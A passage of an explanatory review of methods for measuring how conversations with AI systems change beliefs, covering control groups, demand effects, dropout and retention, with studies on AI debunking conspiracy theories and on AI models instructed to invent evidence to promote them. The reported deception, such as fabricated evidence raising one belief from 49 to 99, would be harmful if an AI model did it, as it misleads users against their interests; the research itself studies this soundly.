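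| A neutral chat with the same AI | The discussion of zoos, including whatever participants thought of for themselves |
| Writing down their own thoughts about zoos | What the AI added to people's own reflection |
| Reading the AI's arguments as a fixed text | The back-and-forth, such as replies to a person's own objections |

If ratings fell by 20 points in the persuasion group and by 8, 9, 13 and 17 points in these four control groups, the treatment effect would be 12, 11, 7 or 3 points, depending on the control group. All four figures would be correct. Readers who compare two studies without checking the control groups could easily conclude that one AI is four times as persuasive as another when the two are equally persuasive.

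A neutral chat is a sensible default control for testing whether a conversation with an AI changes what people think about the subject discussed, because it keeps the AI, the typing and the time the same. It can't separate the effect of the AI's arguments from that of the participant's own second thoughts; a reflection group is better for that. A fixed-text control can hide a chatbot's effect if the text is also persuasive. Meyer and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a chatbot arguing that genetically modified organisms are safe had no more impact than a list of the same arguments, but both may have persuaded people equally well.

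### Guessing what the researcher wants

A control group corrects only for influences that affect both groups equally. Hearing an AI defend zoos gives participants a clue to the answer the researcher wants, which a control group that chatted about travel doesn't get. Demand effects can therefore be mistaken for persuasion even in a randomised experiment.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for them by giving the game away. They repeated five well-known political science designs online, with more than 12,000 participants, and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. Their measure was

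(treatment effect among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment effect among people not told).

In one experiment, Mummolo and Peterson had people choose between news articles from friendly and hostile outlets. They told some participants to expect a preference for the friendly outlet and others to expect the reverse. If participants like to help researchers confirm a hypothesis, the first group should have shown a stronger preference for the friendly outlet, but neither message moved the results in the direction it described. They then offered some participants 25 cents to answer as the hypothesis predicted. This changed answers in only some of the experiments, and there was still no detectable difference when they pooled all of them.

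Inattention may explain part of this. Many participants could not pick out the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) reports a researcher named Sood's suggestion that demand effects may be missing only because so few people follow the study closely. In that case their absence would not be very reassuring, because people who miss a sentence about the hypothesis may also miss the treatment.

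It is unclear how far the result carries over to AI persuasion. Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratories came mainly from subtle cues in people's dealings with the researchers, which an online survey removes. A chatbot that argues with someone for ten minutes may bring back some of that pressure, and it is hard to reply to it without paying attention. In the political experiments, only a third of participants who weren't told the hypothesis guessed it. Far more would presumably guess it in a persuasion study, because the chatbot's aim is obvious. Telling participants the hypothesis would then change little, so finding no effect from telling them would be weaker evidence that demand effects are absent.

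Another approach is to estimate how much experimenter demand could bias the ratings. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants believed the researchers wanted in 11 standard economic tasks. If some people feel pressure to answer high and others to answer low, the answer they would give without pressure should lie between the two. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and the paper concludes that typical demand effects are probably modest. If belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.13 is about 3 points, which is small next to a 12-point effect. It would matter more for the shifts of a fifth of a standard deviation, or 5 points, that Jakesch and colleagues found with their opinionated writing assistant, though most of their participants had not noticed the slant and so had little to comply with.

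A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is usually enough to deal with demand effects. In AI persuasion studies, it would help to tell a random share of participants that the researchers expect no change, and see whether the measured persuasion effect shrinks.

### Sticking to the first answer

People may also feel bound by their first answer. This concern led Jakesch and colleagues to leave their question about earlier beliefs until the end, and many other researchers to avoid asking beforehand. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this concern in six studies by running the same experiments with and without repeated questions. The results were much the same, and Clifford and colleagues encouraged other researchers to ask twice.

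The larger replication by Jordan and colleagues did find that repeating questions made the estimated effects smaller, by about 20% on average (with an uncertainty range of about 12% to 29%). They gave six political experiments to 13,163 people and randomly varied, for each person, which experiments used repeated questions. Putting more unrelated questions between the two ratings did not reduce this bias. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias.

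Whether asking for ratings both before and after gives a more accurate estimate than asking only afterwards depends on the size of the study. Suppose the true effect is 12 points, ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, and asking beforehand shrinks the measured effect by 20%. With 100 people per group, asking only afterwards gives a typical error of 3.5 points. Asking twice reduces the random part of the error to 2.1 points but adds a bias of 2.4, for a combined error of about 3.2, which is slightly better. With 1,000 people per group, the typical error is 1.1 points when asking only afterwards and about 2.5 when asking twice, nearly all of it bias. So the standard advice to ask twice suits small studies and weak effects, but a very large study of a strong persuader could get a more accurate average by leaving out the first rating. This bias is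 more likely to make a before-and-after study understate persuasion than exaggerate it.

Jordan and colleagues also asked people whether their view had changed since the earlier question. Among those whose answers had changed, 39% reported the change correctly, 50% said their view was about the same, and 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. Some of those who reported no change may have been right, since a move of one step on a coarse scale can reflect little change in view. Clifford and colleagues had found similar confusion and took it as reassuring, because people who can't remember their first answer can't stick to it. Consistent with this reasoning, the replication's estimated effects were 54% smaller with repeated questions among people who correctly judged their own change or lack of it, but only 2% smaller among everyone else. Jordan and colleagues warn against relying on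 this comparison, because the treatment itself affected who judged correctly.

### People who leave partway through

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but dropout can undo this. Suppose a conversation with an AI lowers the ratings of half of a 100-person group by 30 points and leaves the other half's unchanged, for an average fall of 15. If 20 of the unmoved people get annoyed and quit, the average fall among the 80 who remain is nearly 19, which makes the AI look more persuasive than it was.

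People who quit because of the first rating leave before being assigned to a group, so their dropout shrinks the sample and may make it less typical, but it doesn't bias the comparison between groups. The smaller sample can still cancel out the precision gained by asking twice. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the expected gain assumes the choice of design does not affect sample size.

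The first ratings help with dropout during the conversation, because the researcher can check whether the people who left each group had started with similar views. She can also recalculate the effect assuming that everyone who left was unmoved, which in this example returns the average fall to 15. Equal dropout rates are only partly reassuring, because an argumentative chatbot and a dull neutral one may drive away the same number of people but different kinds. Dropout is usually higher when researchers retest people weeks later.

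### A rating after every message

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show when during it a person's belief changed. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had participants rate a claim again after every message from the AI, usually four times in all. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5, argued against whichever side the person had started on. People in the control group rated one claim, such as that social media are making people stupid, while discussing a different one, such as that dogs are better than cats.

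Moore and colleagues sorted 84 participants by how their ratings changed over time and found two groups of similar size. One barely moved, ending 4 points closer to the AI's side on average. The other ended 44 points closer, after a large early shift and a partial drift back. Asking only at the start and the end would miss that early peak.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that asking people the same question six times can change their behaviour and may encourage them to settle on an answer. A control group that answers just as often lets researchers correct for any drift caused by the asking alone. It doesn't let them correct for the asking making people harder to persuade, since that would affect only the persuasion group. To test for that effect, a researcher would have to randomly assign some people in the persuasion group to give only the first and last ratings.

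The control group is also important because the AI always takes the opposite side, so regression to the mean moves nearly everyone in the AI's direction and is counted as persuasion. The comparison with the control group is weak, since the reported group sizes appear to leave only nine people in it, and Moore and colleagues caution that they recruited some groups at different times and filled them by quota. Regression could hardly produce an average shift of 44 points, but it could account for the 4-point shift.

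### An average over people

People's ratings move even without any influence from the AI, so sorting people by how far their ratings moved doesn't show how far the AI moved them. The two groups are therefore not necessarily persuadable and unpersuadable people.

In the earlier example, people who start at 80 would average 72 without persuasion. With a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8, their second ratings would scatter around 72 with a standard deviation of 15. If the scatter is roughly bell-shaped, about 21% of them would mark 60 or less without persuasion. In the persuasion group, which averages 60, about half would. The conversation raised the share of people at 60 or below by about 29 percentage points. Ana is one of those people, but we can't tell from her two ratings whether she would have marked 60 or less without the conversation.

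Even the full distribution of ratings in both groups does not show who was persuaded. Suppose two people would end at 60 and 80 without the conversation, and the ratings after it are 50 and 70. Each person may have dropped by 10, or one may have reacted against the conversation and risen from 60 to 70 while the other dropped from 80 to 50. Both cases have an average effect of −10 and would give the researcher identical data from the two groups.

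Could she instead put Ana through both conditions, one after the other? Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, set out what such a design measures. They allow each person to have a different treatment effect, and also a carryover, meaning whatever the first condition does to the second answer. If Ana has the persuasive conversation first and the neutral one second, the difference between her ratings after each is

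her treatment effect + any drift in her view − the carryover from the persuasion.

This design works tolerably for the wording of survey questions, where the carryover may be small, but persuasion is supposed to carry over. If Ana is still fully persuaded during the neutral chat, the carryover equals the effect, and the difference between her two conditions is zero, apart from drift. Averaging over people who take the two conditions in opposite orders doesn't remove the bias. By Liu and Zhang's formula, full carryover from the persuasion and none from the neutral chat would produce an estimate half the size of the true average effect.

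The average effect among people who resemble Ana, such as those who trust AI or know little about zoos, is a better guess about the effect on her than the overall average. Researchers need large samples to estimate it, since each subgroup contains only a fraction of the participants. It is still an average, and people who share these traits with Ana may have reacted to the conversation quite differently.

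## AI dialogues about conspiracy theories

The best-known study to combine belief ratings with a control group is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory, and had more than half of them argue about it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Psychologists had widely regarded such beliefs as resistant to evidence. The topic suits research on belief change because most conspiracy theories are false, so a lower belief rating is usually more accurate.

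### From a person's own theory to a number

Many earlier attempts at debunking gave everyone the same rebuttal. Costello and colleagues suspected that these attempts failed because people believe the same theory for different reasons and often know more about it than the person arguing with them. Their two main experiments used an AI model, which could answer each person's own reasons.

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, and the evidence that had led them to believe it.
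2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a single sentence.
3. The participant rated that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true").
4. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss the theory with the AI and 40% to a neutral chat.
5. After three rounds of conversation, lasting 8.4 minutes on average, the participant rated the same sentence again.

In the persuasion group, the AI received each participant's reasons and first rating, along with instructions to persuade the participant that the theory was unsupported. The control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

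The analysis included only people who had rated their theory above the midpoint. Of the 1,055 people who completed the opening questions in the first experiment, 72% qualified. Most of the others believed no conspiracy theory or described something that the AI did not classify as one. A few gave a rating below 50, and the AI had wrongly summarised the theories of a few others.

The results, as first published in 2024, were as follows.

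| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect (points) | −16.8 | −12.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | −19.7 to −13.8 | −14.7 to −10.1 |
| Average fall, persuasion group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Average fall, control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |

In the first experiment, 27% of the persuasion group ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Selecting believers can make average ratings fall through regression to the mean, but the control group's ratings hardly fell, so this effect was small.

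Because the AI wrote the sentence that people rated, its wording could have affected the result. For example, people could easily back away from a summary that overstated their view. Costello and colleagues checked this with 303 people in the first experiment whose theory closely matched one of 15 standard statements that everyone had also rated. The effect was 12 points on the standard wording, compared with 16.8 on the AI's wording, though the gap may partly be because these 303 people differed from the rest.

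Rating the 15 standard theories first might also have prompted some people to name a theory they didn't really believe. The second experiment left out those ratings, defined the term "conspiracy theory", and asked whether people found any such theory compelling. The share who named one they believed fell to 65%. Participants could also no longer paste text into the survey, which made it harder to have another AI answer for them.

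The effect was smaller among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world. It was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4 that barely excluded zero.

### Retests, other theories and intentions

Costello and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment to rate their theory again ten days and two months after the conversation. At both retests, the average rating was not significantly different from the rating at the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, and they could have been the ones who had gone back to their old view. If all of them had returned to their first rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

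The conversations also affected beliefs that the AI had not discussed. Average belief in the standard theories fell by 3.1 points in the persuasion group and rose by 1.6 in the control group, which had a neutral chat. For theories that a person had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the persuasion group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's drop looks like regression to the mean. The difference between the groups was still detectable two months later.

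In the second experiment, participants who had argued with the AI said they were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their interest in joining a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, but few people had wanted to protest in the first place. These are self-reported intentions, which are weaker evidence than actions.

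### The few theories that were true

Roughly 25 participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. If the method leads people towards the truth, the AI should not have lowered their belief ratings. On average these ratings rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The data are therefore compatible with the AI having reduced true beliefs as much as false ones.

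Costello and colleagues also report that the effect on true theories differed significantly from the effect on the others, by 21 points (interval 8 to 33). The two intervals are hard to reconcile, because a difference between two effects normally can't be estimated more precisely than the less precise of the two. The narrower interval may rest on the assumption that ratings of true theories vary no more than ratings of false ones, and about 25 people are too few to confirm that.

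Even a clearer result would have reflected the model's behavior as much as the participants'. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims from a sample of conversations and found 127 true and one misleading. A model that sticks to true claims has few arguments against a true theory, so researchers need an AI that makes bad arguments to test whether people can resist them.

### An expression of concern and a correction

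In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that a paper has a problem the journal is still evaluating. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper's screening rules did not match those in the analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. Costello and his co-authors had reported the problems to the journal. They said a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

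In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added correction files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After corrected screening, the first experiment has 748 participants and the second has 1,346. Of these 2,094, 2,044 gave ratings before and after the conversation. In the revised abstract, the reduction in belief is still about 20%. The effects of 16.8 and 12.3 points are the 2024 estimates, and their exact values may change.

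The correction seems unlikely to change the result much. The sample in the abstract is 146 people, or about 7%, smaller than before. If the correction only removed people, and those people had moved 20 points further than everyone else, the average change would shrink by about 1.3 points. The spliced rows could matter in other ways, such as by pairing one person's first rating with another's second, but such random mismatches would be more likely to obscure an effect than to create one.

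Independent replication is better reassurance. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. Their replication is valuable because Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on most of the follow-up studies.

### Which part of the conversation changes beliefs

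The 2024 experiments compared the dialogues only with a neutral chat, so they did not show how much of the fall in belief came from people reconsidering on their own. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) addressed this by assigning 1,297 people to different versions of the dialogue with GPT-4, including eight in which the AI discussed the theory. Beliefs still fell when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, when the AI was concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The exception was a version in which the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, which had no detectable effect.

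That version is close to the reflection group that the 2024 experiments lacked. People thought about their theory and talked with an AI meant to change their minds, but their belief in the theory did not measurably fall. Each version had at most about 160 people on average, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, reflection alone is unlikely to account for a fall of 12 points or more.

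The version that announced the AI's aim also provides evidence about demand effects. If people lowered their ratings mainly to please the researchers, removing the counterevidence should have made little difference, since the AI's aim was just as obvious without it. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an experiment with 955 people in which beliefs fell whether or not participants recognised the AI as an AI.

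In *Just the facts*, people who said they felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. The experiment supports their explanation, because the effect vanished without the evidence. But someone the AI had misled with invented evidence could sincerely give the same reason.

### Theories tied to prejudice and party

Some conspiracy theories are tied to hostility towards a group, which might make them harder to change through argument. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some participants discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others chatted with it about working from home. A third group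 only read that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory.

The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the neutral chat and by 9.3 points relative to the warning alone. This implies that the warning lowered belief by about 4 points, which could be compliance or a genuine change in belief. Rabb and colleagues argue that the comparison with the warning rules out a demand effect, because the warning also told people that the researchers disapproved of their belief. This is a better check than most persuasion studies include, although a short warning puts less pressure on people than several minutes of polite argument.

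Participants' feelings changed less than their beliefs. The conversation had no significant effect on how favourably participants as a whole viewed Jews, but among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose 7.3 points more than in the control group.

Rabb and colleagues retested 896 of the participants after five to six weeks, and their results show why a retest needs a control group too. In the debunking group, average belief fell from 82 to 67 during the conversation and was 70 at the retest, so about 80% of the fall remained. But the control group's belief had also fallen by then, apparently through regression to the mean, which narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers estimated that 49% of the effect had lasted, based on how much of each person's immediate change remained.

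The effect also held for a belief tied to political loyalty. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. AI fact-checking reduced their confidence in those claims more than a neutral chat or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information. Confidence fell most among the strongest believers, though regression to the mean may account for some of that.

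### Theories only a few days old

When discussing old conspiracy theories, an AI can draw on decades of investigation. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when little evidence exists. They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses covered 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, whose written accounts suggested, at least tentatively, that they suspected a conspiracy.

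Participants discussed the event with a version of Google's Gemini, debated with it whether cats or dogs make better companions, or read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information about the event. Compared with the pet debate, the conversation about the event lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. Compared with the list, the reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points. Reading the list therefore had little effect. The conversation may have lowered belief more because the AI addressed people's own suspicions, or because it gave them more to read.

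These effects are about half the size of those in 2024, possibly for reasons other than the lack of evidence. The newer experiments used different models and included people who were unsure as well as firm believers. In the Trump experiment, the doubtful cases had an average starting rating just below the midpoint, so their ratings had less room to fall.

More people also quit the debunking conversation. In the Trump experiment, 32 left it before the end, compared with 3 in the chat about pets and none in the group that read the list. Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone who quit had not changed their beliefs. Under a stricter test, which makes worst-case assumptions about who left, the debunking conversation still had an effect on belief in people's own theories when compared with the chat about pets. In the Trump experiment, it was no longer clear that the conversation worked better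 than the list.

In conversations about the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on facts and reasoning than it did with old theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. This does not quite contradict *Just the facts*, because pointing out that a theory lacks evidence is itself an argument about evidence. But the fall in ratings is harder to assess, because a week after a shooting nobody can check whether someone who moves from 70 to 60 on "there is a cover-up" has become more accurate. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies.

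An AI that argues against a conspiracy theory can be wrong about basic facts. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the AI denied that Kirk had been murdered. Costello and colleagues kept such conversations in the main analysis and found that leaving them out made little difference to the immediate effects.

The evidence is mixed on whether the conversations made people less suspicious of later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, 270 of the original believers answered questions about it. Those who had talked with the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth. A preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, with 872 people, found no such effect on suspicions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. It found a 3.3-point reduction in general conspiracy beliefs, but this shrank to 2.3 points and was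 no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

Even a solid reduction in these general beliefs would not clearly be an improvement. One of them was that governments conceal their role in harming their own citizens, as the American government did with MK Ultra.

### An AI that argues for the conspiracy

In all these studies the AI argued against the theory, so they can't show whether people were responding to the truth of its case or just to its skill. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of conversation but randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. In three of the experiments, the AI's instructions allowed it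 to invent evidence. The consent form had warned participants that information in the study might not be accurate.

One participant initially gave a rating of 49 to the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The AI supplied fabricated evidence, and the rating rose to 99.

Most people's beliefs changed less, but on average they shifted in the direction the AI argued, whether for or against a conspiracy theory. The table shows the results for models that could invent evidence and usually followed their instructions.

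| Model | Change when arguing for (points) | Change when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards, promoted conspiracy theories about as readily and successfully as the version without them. The last three models appear more persuasive than GPT-4o, but they were tested in a later experiment with younger participants, and they wrote at least twice as much per conversation.

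The study had no neutral-chat group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in one. This matters less than it would in a study of firm believers. With GPT-4o without safeguards, people who heard the case for a theory ended about 26 points higher than those who heard the case against it. Because people were randomly assigned, that difference can be attributed to which case they heard, even without a neutral group. Working out how much of it was a rise and how much was a fall requires assuming that ratings would otherwise have stayed the same, which is reasonable for people who start near the middle of the scale.

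Costello and colleagues found one possible advantage for truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because the average starting rating was 55 and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

People who said at the outset that they trusted AI more changed their belief ratings more, in both directions. In the Talk2AI project, people who trusted AI more had only reported more change.

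### What participants thought of the AI that misled them

Participants also rated the AI before learning that it might have lied to them. In the first experiment, those who had heard the case for the conspiracy gave it 6.2 out of 10 for providing new information, compared with 5.1 from those who had heard the case against. The first group also rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 vs. 3.8 out of 5) and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI in general rose more. The two groups saw the AI as about equally unbiased. One sentence in the paper, about all four experiments pooled, says that the AI that argued against the theories got the better ratings, but this contradicts the abstract and the results of the separate experiments and is probably a mistake.

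Participants had chosen a theory they found partly credible, and Costello and colleagues suggest that they preferred the AI that argued for the theory because that AI agreed with them, while the other challenged them. Its score for new information may simply reflect invented evidence, which participants couldn't have heard before.

Belief ratings can show how far a conversation with an AI moved people, and ratings of the AI can show how they felt about it, but neither shows whether people moved towards the truth. Suppose a participant's belief rating changed by 13 points and they gave the AI's arguments 4 out of 5. A researcher who didn't know the theory or which side the AI took couldn't tell whether the participant had learned the truth or been deceived, because these results would be typical of either. If anything, people rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy.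 Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen person who heard the case for the conspiracy would score the AI higher for new information than a randomly chosen person who heard the case against it about 60% of the time.

### Correcting people afterwards

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a fresh AI model, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant whose belief in chemical spraying had risen from 49 to 99 finished at 10.

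The correction took place under ideal conditions. It came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had read, and followed a disclosure by the researchers. Outside a study, someone may never learn that the AI lied. People who have just confirmed that they were probably misled are also under some pressure to lower their rating.

The fall might also mean only that people follow whichever AI they heard last. The fourth experiment provides some evidence against this. In it, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and the reduction in their belief persisted afterward.

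### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the conspiracy, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the conspiracy, the proportion who would publish a supporting post rose by only about 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, which was not quite statistically significant, and by 4 with Gemini 3 Pro.

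The same conversations had changed private belief by about the same amount in both directions. The difference in posting also appeared among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side, so willingness to post depended on something besides belief. Costello and colleagues think people may be more cautious about what they share than about what they believe, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

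They also argue that demand effects can't explain the pattern, because the pressure to please the researchers would be the same for beliefs and for posts. But participants might assume that university researchers would rather they didn't spread conspiracy theories, whatever the AI had argued, which would discourage posts supporting the theories more than it would affect private ratings on a slider.

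### Requiring the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for them raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

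OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the final experiment, behaved similarly without the instruction. When assigned to promote the conspiracy, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the conspiracy in most of the others. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was assigned to convince.

When GPT-4o was required to be truthful and did argue for a conspiracy theory, its effect was about 64% as large as before. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. Even in the experiments that allowed it to make things up, most of GPT-4o's claims were not false, and belief rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Fact-checking everything the AI said would therefore not reliably show which participants it had misled. Costello and colleagues had to check the theories themselves to tell which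 direction of belief change was more accurate. They classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

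## Retests after weeks and months

A belief rating taken right after a conversation can reflect temporary influences. The AI's arguments are still fresh, and the participant hasn't had time to think of a reply and may lower their rating to end the exchange politely. A retest gives these influences time to fade. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, people rated their belief in their theories about as low after two months as they had right after the conversation, which politeness towards a chatbot is unlikely to explain. Effects on political opinions have been less durable, with half or more of the effect typically gone after a month.

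### The retention ratio

Researchers often summarise a retest with a retention ratio:

retention ratio = treatment effect at the retest ÷ treatment effect immediately afterwards.

In this invented example, both groups start at 80.

| | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion group | 80 | 62 | 70 |
| Control group | 80 | 77 | 76 |
| Treatment effect | | −15 | −6 |

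After subtracting the control group's drift, 6 points of the original 15-point fall remained, a retention ratio of 40%. A researcher who looked only at the persuasion group would see 10 points remaining from an 18-point fall and report 56%. That figure is too high because it includes drift that also occurred in the control group.

The 40% is an average, so some people may have kept much more of their shift than others. It could also understate how much persuasion lasted, if the immediate effect was inflated. If 5 of the 15 points were politeness that wore off the same day, only 10 points were real persuasion, and the 6 points left at the retest were 60% of that.

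A single retest doesn't show whether the effect is still shrinking. If 40% of the effect remains after one month, it may keep shrinking at the same rate, leaving 16% after two months and about 6% after three. Or it may have dropped to 40% in the first few days and then stayed there.

### British political opinions after a month

The largest study of AI persuasion with a retest ran in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports its three experiments, in which 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about an issue, talked with an AI for nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

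The often-quoted figure of 76,977 participants includes some people more than once, because many took part in more than one experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of different individuals at 42,357. The sample is therefore narrower than the larger figure suggests, but the overlap shouldn't bias the comparisons, because the researchers randomly assigned people in each experiment.

In the first experiment, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The researchers asked participants for their opinions again a month later. The table covers people who answered both times.

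| GPT-4o's method | Immediate effect (points) | Effect after one month (points) | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Second conversation, on a wider range of issues | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| Written message | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

Conversation was clearly more persuasive than the message at first, by nearly 3 points, but a month later its lead had shrunk to about 0.2 points. Perhaps some of the extra effect came from the pressure of a partner answering back, which ended with the chat. Anyone who took only immediate ratings would have concluded that conversation was a much better method.

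These estimates are too imprecise to show whether people retain what they read better than what they discuss. The 95% confidence interval for the message's effect after a month runs from 1.5 to 4.5 points. Even if its immediate effect was exactly 6.05 points, the retention ratio could be anywhere from 25% to 74%. The same calculation for the first conversation gives an overlapping range of 24% to 48%.

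### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight strategies for making an AI persuasive. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. For open-source models, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and sending the reply it picked added 2.3 points.

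The methods that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. Choosing the most persuasive draft lowered the open-source models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. An AI model checked the claims, but its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

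The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models may have made more mistakes when they produced more claims. In one version, the researchers told a model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive than a model told to use real information. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

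The loss of accuracy was avoidable. When the researchers trained open-source models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by about 5 points and persuasiveness hardly changed.

The one-month retest covered only GPT-4o in the first experiment, before the researchers had trained any model for persuasion, so it can't show how long the effects of the most persuasive and least accurate versions last.

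### American voters before an election

Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). They followed up the American presidential experiment more than a month later.

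More than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, talked with an AI that supported one of them, and then rated it again. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking with the pro-Harris one. Chatbots that agreed with people had little effect.

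Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the effect remained at the follow-up. They did not get this figure by dividing one treatment effect by another. They fitted the equation

third rating − first rating = a + b × (second rating − first rating) + c × first rating + error,

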